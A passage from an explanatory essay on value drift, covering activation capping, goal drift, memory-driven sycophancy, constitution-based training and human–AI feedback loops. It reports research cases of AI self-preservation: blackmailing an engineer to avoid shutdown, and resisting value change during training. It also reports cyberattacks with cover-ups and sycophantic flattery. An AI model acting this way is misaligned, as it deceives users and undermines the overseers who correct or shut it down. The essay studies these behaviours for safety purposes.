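where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is how far $h$ reaches along the axis. Suppose the threshold is 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing happens. If it slips to 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 units in the assistant's direction and returns it to 5. The researchers set the threshold near the assistant's typical position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

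With this anchor in place, models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to prompts that tried to give them a dangerous persona. Their scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the lonely user, Qwen still offered support but gently suggested contact with other people.

This is a good result, though not a complete defence. The dangerous prompts originally worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed. The researchers also picked the settings that did best on these tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. None of the tests covered fiction, which the method would probably make worse, because asking for an unusual narrative voice moves a model along the same axis. The models were smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the users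 in the long conversations were mostly simulated.

The method also keeps a model close to whatever character its training produced. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o changed the model's trained character, so a cap calibrated on that version would have kept it flattering users.

### What happens when two models talk

Conversations between models can show whether a model tends to end up in a particular state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between two copies of the same model. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and content, then subtracted the average for its topic. The conversations started in much the same place but ended in regions that differed by model, which the researchers call attractors. They also cite a more extreme case that Anthropic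 reported in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging symbols.

Ko and Geiping then paired different models. Let $s_A$ be where model A ends up with a copy of itself, $s_B$ where model B does, and $m_A$ where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}.$$

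A value of 0 means that B did not move A toward B's usual ending, and 1 means that A moved all the way there. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, averaging 0.27. It also made its partners comment more on the conversation itself, as it habitually does, while some other models made their partners more flattering. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but the pairings that Ko and Geiping list match it only with the closely related GPT-4o mini, so this is weak evidence that it would move as far with any partner.

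These figures reflect both style and substance, and a model may pick up its partner's phrases without changing its opinions. So the researchers had each model fill in a short questionnaire about its view after every turn. Models from the Gemini, GPT and Qwen families tended to soften whichever side they had to argue, and GPT sometimes came to support the side it was supposed to oppose. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. Since the experimenters had assigned the sides, a model that abandoned one wasn't necessarily giving up a value. When nobody assigned sides, each model settled at its own characteristic level of support and did not grow steadily more extreme, which looks more like anchoring than drift.

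### After long arguments and long reading

Geng and colleagues gave models much more material. In one experiment, two models debated moral dilemmas or whether to comply with risky requests for ten rounds. In another, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or did their own research on them, and then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers compared answers and actions before and after. The table shows the percentage that changed for the four models that did every task.

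| | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions | Research: answers | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

Models' stated views and actions often changed by different amounts. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions far more often than its stated views. When one model tried to persuade another, stated views changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A developer who checked an assistant's values only by asking about them could easily miss the changes in its actions.

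Chance explains some of these changes. If a model gives one of two answers 70% of the time, asking it the same question twice will produce different answers $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of the time. Chance can't matter much for GPT-5's political answers, because only 1.7% changed after research. The debates have no such low figure for comparison. But Geng and colleagues also had models rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and after debates GPT-5 had moved an average of 29 points away from its original side, which random variation alone would be unlikely to produce.

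A change of view after a debate might be legitimate, since an assistant that no argument could move would be locked in. The reading experiment is more concerning. Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question, but this did not consistently reduce the shifts. Giving models only those sentences did not reproduce the full effect either. They conclude that the overall framing of the text moved the models more than any specific information about the question. This part of the study used only two models and ten questions, but if the result holds up, an assistant that reads years of Alice's emails could absorb her outlook even if none of the emails argue for it.

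Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately afterwards and did not test how long they lasted. A new conversation with an empty context starts from the same parameters as before, so the shifts should disappear unless something carries the old text forward.

### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Arike and colleagues studied assistants that work unsupervised for long periods. They had each model run a simulated investment fund with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. They then pressured the models towards the other goal with news stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never with a direct order. The drift score is the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its original goal when there is no pressure, minus the share when there is. If these shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

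All four models drifted. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the model's only goal significantly reduced drift in every case. With that reminder, the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the record.

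Newer models do much better on this test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it and found practically no drift over 30 rounds in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then let the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already led astray, with its full record in view. They measured drift in each round as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

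where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that don't. If a model has invested everything, this is simply the share in the wrong stocks, so 70% right and 30% wrong gives 0.3.

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure well on their own, but when given a record of the older GPT-4o mini drifting, they continued the drift and usually made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting generally recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. The ranking of models may not mean much, because the record came from a single run and the effect depended heavily on the setting. The vulnerability seems real, since it appeared in several model families.

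A model's own past can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed their instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the version of Claude that reasons before answering. An assistant that has long done things one way may therefore not follow new instructions, even when nobody has tried to mislead it.

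Loyalty to an assigned goal is different from having stable values, and the two can conflict. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, a hospital tells the agent to put insured patients first, while critically ill patients may die waiting. An agent that starts treating the sickest first counts as drifting, yet many people would say it has kept the more important value. Arike and colleagues saw more drift away from profit than away from cutting emissions. A similar conflict might partly explain this, if training had made the models somewhat inclined to protect the environment. But they point out that models drifted in both directions, so such inclinations can't be the whole explanation.

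### What stored memory adds

In a common design for an assistant's memory, the system extracts statements about the user from past chats, such as "the user is vegetarian", and adds them to the instructions for each new conversation.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with lists of this kind. In 200 cases, the list included a belief or trait of the user's, and the user then asked a neutral question that called for an objective answer. The median model gave way to the user's view in 97% of cases. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this figure shows that nearly all the models shared the weakness, but not how often it matters in ordinary use. Cases that touched on the user's identity produced the most sycophantic answers.

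Some of the problem comes from how memory systems summarise. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of three such systems, found more sycophancy when models used stored memories than when they reread the old chats. Extracting the memories accounted for much of the increase. One plausible reason is that a summary leaves out doubts. For example, if Alice wonders one evening whether her doctor is too strict, the system might store "Alice thinks her doctor is too strict", which records a passing mood as a settled opinion.

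It is debatable whether any of this changes an assistant's values. An assistant that agrees with every user gives different people different answers, but its standard is still to please whoever is asking. *OP-Bench* (2026) describes what it calls value-level sycophancy, in which an assistant consistently takes its user's side in moral or social dilemmas, whatever the circumstances. This comes closer to a difference in values. If a husband and wife describe the same quarrel to their own assistants, which run on the same model, and each assistant blames the absent spouse, the model is no longer applying one standard of fairness to both of them. Researchers could test for this by telling an assistant the same story from both sides, with and without stored memories.

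Deleting all memory would prevent these effects, but Alice's assistant also needs to remember her allergies. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an assistant can tell when to ignore a memory, limit its role, update it or use it. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases in which memory was helpful, and found that how well a model used memory in those cases was only weakly related to how well it avoided misusing memory in others. GPT-5.2 misused memories least, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful ones. So an assistant can become less sycophantic without becoming forgetful. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) suggests testing filters on what assistants write into memory, and recommends measuring how much useful personalisation remains.

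Users could apply a simple filter themselves. If Alice can read and edit the list, she can delete the line about her doctor, or add the date and the reason she said it. She can also ask the assistant an important question twice, once with memory on and once with it off. If it agrees with her only when memory is on, she should trust its agreement less.

### When the developer replaces the model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested at losing a model whose manner they relied on, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in early 2026. These changes were deliberate, so they aren't drift, but a person attached to GPT-4o may have seen more change overnight than years of gradual adaptation would have brought.

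People may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or its jokes, so the protests don't show that its values were better than its successor's, or even different. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 had also pleased users by flattering them. Finding out whether a replacement changes an assistant's values would require giving both versions the same dilemmas and tasks. Developers could publish these comparisons whenever they retire a model, so users could tell a change in tone from a change in the advice they can expect.

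A model that behaves well on one test may not behave well elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several Anthropic models in fictional scenarios where an AI can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to benefit from Anthropic's broader training methods. A user switching between the two models could not have seen this difference from their blackmail scores alone.

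Keeping the old memory file makes replacing a model less abrupt. The new model has a record that Alice wants to eat better, though it may weigh her health against her pleasure differently. But the file can also pass on the old model's faults. If a sycophantic assistant recorded that Alice is right to distrust her doctor, its successor starts from that premise. The investment experiments by Menon and colleagues suggest that even a model that behaves well on its own may continue a worse predecessor's behavior when given its record. Those experiments used full transcripts, which probably have a stronger effect than a short list of notes, but a developer would still do well to check old memories before giving them to a new model.

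### A written description of the values

Training is the main anchor that survives all these changes, and a constitution can guide it. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. The document is the company's final authority on how it intends Claude to behave, and the company aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) reports that an earlier version relied on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one leaves more to judgement in each situation. Judgement may work better in unforeseen cases, but it makes the assistant's decisions harder for Alice to predict, and she needs to predict them to delegate safely.

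A document can give successive models the same reference point, whoever writes and amends it, but it can't ensure that the models match it. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". How closely a model matches the document depends on how its developer uses the text in training.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of doing this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of their fictional scenarios, across three kinds. They first trained it on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test but in which the AI did nothing wrong, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for refusing, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much training text, it fell to about 1%.

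In another kind of training example, a user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI gives advice in line with the constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result from about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, and the model also did better on a broader audit. When the researchers left out the last step in preparing this data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

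Training models on both documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through a further stage of training on harmlessness. This persistence matters because later training could otherwise undo a value anchor.

The researchers' explanation fits well with the Assistant Axis. They think that when a model meets a situation its safety training didn't cover, it falls back on what it learned about AI behavior from ordinary text, including science fiction, and that better stories improve what it falls back on. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character. The experiment didn't include long-term users who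 had renamed their assistant and given it a new personality, but the result is a reason to test whether doing so makes its values less stable.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to teach principles as well as conduct. The researchers trained models on documents about a written specification of their values before teaching them how to behave. Two models could then receive identical behavioural training and still generalise to different values, depending on which specification their documents described. The same good behaviour is compatible with several underlying standards, much as Alice's salads could express concern for her health or for animals, so examples alone may not determine which standard a model learns.

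### How far the anchor reaches

These results come mostly from small and medium-sized models, and from scenarios much shorter than a year of conversation with one person. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. They also found that, even after training on the constitution, models described Claude's beliefs somewhat differently from what they called their own, which suggests that they had not fully taken on the character.

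A later assessment from the same company is more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AIs have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training carries over to quite different tests, but whose own first attempt shows how easily training can fail to do so. Still, Lindsey's warning should make us less confident that a model that behaves well in a dilemma about blackmail will also behave well over years of conversations about loneliness.

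Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Developers who want to know why an assistant acted a certain way will therefore learn less from reading what it wrote, and will have a greater need for methods that inspect its activations. Lu and colleagues suggest using the Assistant Axis in this way, to monitor whether a model is leaving its intended character while people are using it.

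A stronger anchor can also make mistakes harder to fix. Some models have acted to preserve their values during training, as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) notes of Claude 3 Opus. If a developer firmly anchors the wrong values, the model may therefore resist correction. Menon and colleagues raise a similar worry about agents that never drift. Activation capping has an advantage because developers can remove the cap without the model's cooperation, whereas values instilled by training can influence how the model responds to further training.

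What the values are also matters, since one of them can be willingness to accept correction. In one scenario from Kutasov and colleagues, an AI learns that its company will wipe it and that the man in charge is having an affair. Before it was trained on advice about other people's dilemmas, a model reasoned that the wipe would end its ability to serve its goal, so it had to use the affair against him. Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008 about why an agent would resist being switched off. After the training, the model considered blackmail, rejected it and accepted the wipe as a legitimate company decision. Its written reasoning may not show everything that led to the choice, but here it held to its values and let people shut it down.

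## What happens when the person and the AI adapt to each other

Most of the experiments described so far let only one party change. Either a chatbot with fixed instructions talked to people, or a model read text that did not respond to it. Over years of use, Alice and her assistant each keep changing in response to the other, and the outcome can differ from what either effect alone would suggest. Some simple arithmetic illustrates this, using invented numbers because nobody has measured these quantities in a real pair.

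Suppose Alice's priorities lie on a scale from 0, where family always comes before career, to 1, where career always comes first. Her position is $h$ and her assistant's is $m$. At each step, both move part of the way toward each other:

$$h \leftarrow h + a(m-h), \qquad m \leftarrow m + b(h-m).$$

Here $a$ is the share of the gap that Alice closes and $b$ is the share that the assistant closes. Let her start at 0 and the assistant at 1, with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$. The assistant moves four times as far as she does at every step, so it covers four-fifths of the distance and they meet at 0.2. In general, from starting positions $h_0$ and $m_0$, they meet at

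$$\frac{b\,h_0 + a\,m_0}{a+b}.$$

Now suppose the assistant never changes, so $b = 0$. Alice is as impressionable as before, because she still closes 5% of the gap at each step. But she now covers the whole distance herself and ends at 1.

Next, suppose something also pulls Alice back toward 0 with a strength of 0.05, such as regular dinners with her sister. With a fixed assistant, the two pulls balance when $0.05(1-h) = 0.05h$, which puts her at 0.5. An assistant that adapts keeps moving until it agrees with her, which leaves only the anchor's pull, so both end at 0. Alice first rises to about 0.14 around the eighth step, and she is still at 0.03 after fifty steps.

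| | Assistant stays at 1 | Assistant adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has no anchor | She ends at 1 | Both end at 0.2 |
| An anchor pulls Alice toward 0 | She ends at 0.5 | Both end at 0 |

### The party that does not move

Without the anchor, this is the smallest case of a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each member of a group repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and other people's, and a well-connected group ends in agreement. The Friedkin–Johnsen model described earlier adds an anchor, so disagreement can last. In the terms of *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), Alice has a susceptibility of 0.95 because she is anchored, and her assistant, which has no anchor, has a susceptibility of 1. That small difference is enough to bring them both back to where she started.

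So the party that stays fixed determines where the others end up, even if its pull is weak. If Alice's anchor had a strength of 0.01, she and the adapting assistant would still end at 0, only later. If two parties stay fixed, the others settle between them. For example, a developer might train the assistant toward a constitution that sits at 1. If that pull also has a strength of 0.05, Alice settles at about 0.17 and the assistant at about 0.33, and they continue to disagree indefinitely.

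The conclusion that an adaptable assistant is safer than a fixed one is only partly right, because averaging rules leave out any incentive to change the person. The assistant in this arithmetic drifts toward whomever it talks to and gains nothing by changing them. The planners that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist chose their actions because a converted Bob was easier to please.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such arithmetic still holds when agents communicate in ordinary language. The researchers built groups of 20 agents that used language models to discuss an invented policy. Each agent's belief was a number stored outside the language model, and the researchers could set how stubborn each agent was. Groups of pliable agents came to agree, while groups with stubborn camps kept disagreeing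 at close to the levels the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts. A minority whose beliefs never changed drew the majority toward its position, and a larger minority drew the majority further. Since the researchers had built the averaging rule into the agents, these results don't show that people behave the same way.

### When small misreadings add up

Akbar and colleagues' pliable agents started with an average belief of 0.50, so averaging alone would have led them to agree on roughly 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4, but they agreed on 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The models slightly misread or misstated opinions in a consistent direction, and agents with no anchor took on this error again at every turn.

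The same thing could happen to a pair. Suppose Alice's assistant always hears her as 0.05 more career-minded than she is. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$ and no anchor, the two never settle. They drift upward together by

$$\frac{ab \times 0.05}{a+b} = 0.002$$

per step, or about 0.2 in a hundred steps. Neither of them started out wanting to go there. With her sister pulling at a strength of 0.05, Alice would stop at 0.05. A weak anchor therefore does more against a small persistent error than against a single disagreement, because without it the error has no limit.

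*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* describes how an assistant's misreading of its user might persist. The assistant's guesses stay in the conversation and become premises for its next guesses. In the paper's example, an exhausted worker repeatedly refuses to finish a report. The assistant has already inferred that the worker cares about the job above all else, so it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. The worker eventually gives in, which seems to confirm the guess. The example is hypothetical and the paper has no data, but it suggests that an adapting assistant follows its inferences about the user rather than the user herself, and that some of her behaviour is a response to those inferences.

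### An assistant that pulls toward the past

In the Google DeepMind model that Tomašev and colleagues published in July 2026, the assistant has no fixed values of its own. It keeps a record of the person's values, updates it slowly, and pulls her toward the values recorded there. At the same time, learning from experience moves her toward the values that work best in current conditions.

If conditions stay the same, the assistant only slows the change in a person's values. Its record of her values eventually catches up with her and stops holding her back, and she arrives at the values that suit her circumstances. The result is different if conditions keep changing.

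Take a single value. Let $E$ be the level that works best, $V$ the person's level and $M$ the level in the assistant's record. $E$ rises by $v$ at each step, and the other two change by

$$\Delta V = w(E-V) + \alpha(M-V), \qquad \Delta M = \lambda(V-M).$$

So $w$ is how quickly she learns from the world, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls her, and $\lambda$ is how quickly its record updates. After a while, all three levels rise at the same speed $v$. The record can keep up only if $\lambda(V-M) = v$, so it trails the person by $v/\lambda$. It therefore holds her back by $\alpha v/\lambda$ at each step. To rise by $v$ anyway, she needs a pull from the world of $w(E-V) = v + \alpha v/\lambda$. Her lag behind the world is

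$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$, a person's values trail the world by 0.1 without an assistant. With an assistant for which $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, they trail it by 0.7. Since the world moves 0.01 per step, with the assistant her values suit the conditions of 70 steps ago instead of 10 steps ago.

She may have no reason to suspect the assistant. The gap between her and its record is $v/\lambda$, or 0.2 here, which does not depend on $\alpha$, so an assistant could pull her much harder without resembling her any less. At the model's default sensitivity to this gap, she relies on the assistant 82% of the time, however strong its pull. Tomašev and colleagues add a version in which sycophancy hides part of the gap, and her reliance rises to 90% if it hides half of the squared gap.

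In another version, the person also learns about the world partly through the assistant. If half of what she takes for the outside world is really the assistant's record, her lag grows from 0.7 to 1.6. This seems the most realistic of the additions, because many people already get news and advice from assistants. The larger lag is also a reason to keep some sources of information that do not pass through an assistant.

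### How long recovery takes

Tomašev and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 pairs whose values had 60 dimensions. In the runs where the best values jumped, the researchers counted how many steps people needed to regain 90% of their earlier score, a measure of how well their values suited conditions. Recovery took longer when assistants pulled harder, and was especially slow when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1. After one extreme jump, people with weak assistants ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly. People with strong ones ($\alpha = 0.5$) were still far behind when the run ended, 120 steps later, and were still using their assistants heavily.

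The researchers call this lock-in, but it is closer to a long delay, because they prove in an appendix that the effects of a single shock always fade in their model, however strong the assistants are. With the numbers from the lag example, someone would cover half the distance to the new values in about 40 steps instead of 7. If each step is a month, that is more than three years, which could be long enough to ruin a career or a marriage. But nothing in these equations would make someone's values immune to reasons.

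The conclusions also depend on the assumption that assistants pull people toward their past selves. The persuasion experiments give this little support, since they mostly show people moving toward positions that a chatbot argued for. An assistant with a long memory might well slow a person's change, for example by planning Alice's holidays around what she enjoyed five years ago. Researchers could test this by comparing people whose assistants keep old conversations with people whose assistants don't.

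### Loosening the pull when conditions change

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in their model of a steadily changing world, people do worse the harder the assistant pulls, so any constant pull leaves them worse off than none. They propose that the assistant pull less when a person's values stop suiting her surroundings, and return to its normal strength once her values suit them again.

Reducing the pull is not enough. In the researchers' simulation, the person adapted while the pull was weak, but the assistant's record stayed near her old values, so she was dragged back when the pull returned. The problem largely disappeared when the assistant also updated its record faster during the change. In the lag formula, raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.3 cuts her lag from 0.7 to 0.2 even if the assistant pulls just as hard. The researchers warn that very fast updating could make an assistant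 unstable. It would also make the assistant follow every mood, which brings back the problems of serving whatever the person wants now.

A more serious difficulty is that the assistant would have to know which values suit the world. The simulation supplies this as a number, but a real assistant would need a substitute, such as the user's satisfaction, her income or how well she gets along with others. Choosing any of these involves a judgement about what a good life is.

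The model also treats whatever direction the world moves in as the right one. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights. Suppose a government begins to persecute a minority, and people who object lose friends and jobs. Under the model, the objectors' values no longer suit their surroundings, so an adaptive assistant would stop reminding them of what they used to believe. A fixed pull toward the past would serve them better. The lag formula measures how far behind someone is, but deciding whether that is bad requires a judgement about the change itself.

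### When many pairs adapt at once

People also shape the conditions they adapt to. In one extension of the model, laws and institutions move toward the population's average values while outside forces push them in a new direction. When assistants hold people back, those people also hold back their institutions, an effect Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. If institutions close 5% of the gap to public opinion at each step and the other numbers stay as before, conditions change at 22% of the speed that outside forces alone would produce, compared with 67% without assistants.

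Assistants can also make people more alike. Suppose the circumstances of one group favour a value of +1 and those of another favour −1, and the groups never meet. Their assistants learn from them, but a developer also trains every assistant toward a constitution fixed at 0. If the assistants move toward the constitution as fast as they move toward their users, the groups settle at +0.4 and −0.4 with the same $w$, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. If assistants learn from one another's output faster than from their users, the records of two people who have never met also converge, and neither record matches its own user any longer.

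These extensions are best read as a list of things to check. In their equations, everyone has the same kind of assistant and the same susceptibility, but real differences between people could weaken the effects.

### Hearing one's own opinion as evidence

The models so far track what people think, but not how sure they are. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) makes confidence central, and examines what happens when an AI learns beliefs from people and then teaches those beliefs back to them.

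In one model, $N-1$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the temperature of a lake. Everyone takes imperfect measurements. The people tell the AI what they believe and how confident they are, and the AI combines their reports and announces a result. Each person then combines that result with her own measurements. People mistakenly treat the result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI. They become more confident, report this to the AI, and hear it back again.

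Let $\tau_1$ be the share of each person's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and $\tau_2$ the share of the AI's stated confidence that people accept. A value of 1 means taking a report at face value, and 0.5 means counting it for half. Each trip around the loop multiplies confidence by $(N-1)\tau_1\tau_2$, so the threshold is

$$(N-1)\,\tau_1\tau_2 = 1.$$

Below the threshold, each echo is weaker than the one before, and new measurements eventually correct any error. Above it, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so chance errors in the early measurements outweigh all later ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the group then becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer.

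A large group needs little trust to cross the threshold. With 100 people and one AI, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough. But the researchers note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a million users would not automatically lock in.

For one person and one AI, $N$ is 2 and the condition becomes $\tau_1\tau_2 > 1$. At least one of them must give the other's belief a weight above 1, treating it as stronger evidence than its stated confidence implies. If both weights are 0.8, Alice ends up counting her own evidence about 2.8 times, since $1 + 0.64 + 0.64^2 + \cdots \approx 2.8$. She will be overconfident, but new evidence can still correct her. If the assistant gives her beliefs a weight of 1 and she gives its answers a weight of 1.2, her confidence grows sixfold in ten trips around the loop, without any new evidence. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalised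 AI only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but by their formula, lock-in requires much more trust in a small echo chamber than in a large one.

### From facts to values

The theorem concerns a fact, the temperature of the lake. The group can be wrong about it, and thermometers keep providing evidence. When Alice decides how much her career should matter, it is unclear what would count as a measurement, and many philosophers would deny that there is a correct answer. The theorem therefore can't show that she and her assistant will lock in false values.

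Applying it to values requires a further argument. One version would set aside whether a value is right and rely only on growing confidence in it. Suppose Alice says that she may have been neglecting her work. Her assistant remembers this, and a month later it advises her to take on a project because her career matters to her. She takes this to mean that an outside observer sees her as ambitious, and she describes herself that way more firmly the next time. If this continues, she could become so sure of her ambition that no reason against it would move her. That would be lock-in whether or not her ambition is a mistake.

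That argument needs two assumptions that are not part of the theorem. People would have to treat agreement about their values as evidence, as they would a second thermometer reading. They would also have to keep missing that the assistant got its opinion from them. The second assumption seems plausible for someone who has forgotten an old conversation, but much less plausible if they can read the assistant's memory. An assistant could weaken the loop by saying that its view came from the person and when they expressed it.

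Experience also limits the assistant's influence. If Alice takes on the project and misses her daughter's birthday, her regret comes from missing it rather than from the assistant. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge an AI gains independently of its users can work against lock-in, and that nobody knows how these forces balance.

### Simulated groups and real conversations

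Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop on less factual questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. Opinions converged and became more certain on all four topics.

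The simulated people did not converge on a compromise. In the run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps that averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. Simple averaging would have left them near the middle, so something in the model must have pushed them toward one end. The misreadings that Akbar and colleagues measured are a possible explanation. The result may reflect how language models imitate people more than how people behave, since people have friends, memories and interests outside the conversation.

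Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations between more than 160,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. If people and models were reinforcing each other, variety should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

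They then checked whether the trend turned downward whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model, which had presumably learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, it turned downward at all three switches they could study. The results were weaker when they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences: all six measures of variety pointed downward, but only two were statistically significant.

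The timing of the drops is suggestive, but the researchers say they aren't certain what caused them. A new version differs from the old one in many ways. It may, for example, be better at certain tasks and so attract more of the same requests. Variety in what people type is also only a rough measure of variety in what they value, since people who ask about the same election may want different candidates to win.

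The evidence of a loop is somewhat clearer in language. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports on a study of 740,000 hours of talks and other recordings. In these recordings, people used words that chatbots favour, such as "delve", more often after ChatGPT appeared. Future models may learn from those recordings. Using a chatbot's vocabulary doesn't mean adopting its values, but it shows that people can pick up habits from models, possibly without noticing.

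### A bias that grew in both directions

Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran the best-controlled experiment on feedback between people and AI, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

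New participants, who had shown no overall bias beforehand, then judged the faces, saw the network's answer each time, and could change their own. They chose "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last, which took them about three-quarters of the way from their original rate to the network's. These figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for each set of faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it.

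The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When faces are hard to read, guessing the more common answer improves a system's predictions. To confirm this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with a 3% tilt toward "sad", and it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every set of faces as sad. An assistant that learns someone's values from her choices could exaggerate them in the same way, because choices about difficult matters are often inconsistent. If Alice picks work over family in 53 of 100 close calls, a system that only predicts her next choice might do best by always predicting work.

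When people took the network's place, the bias did not grow. Participants who learned from other people's answers chose "more sad" about 55% of the time, close to the original rate, and people who then interacted with these participants acquired no significant bias. Both the answers and what people believed about their source contributed to the difference. People who believed that the network was a human, and people who believed that human answers came from an AI, still became more biased, but less than people who knew they were interacting with the network.

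The effect can also be good. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. A biased algorithm shifted people's judgements by a comparable amount, but they thought it influenced them less than the accurate one did. The experiment therefore gives reason to worry about biased assistants, but not to avoid learning from AI in general.

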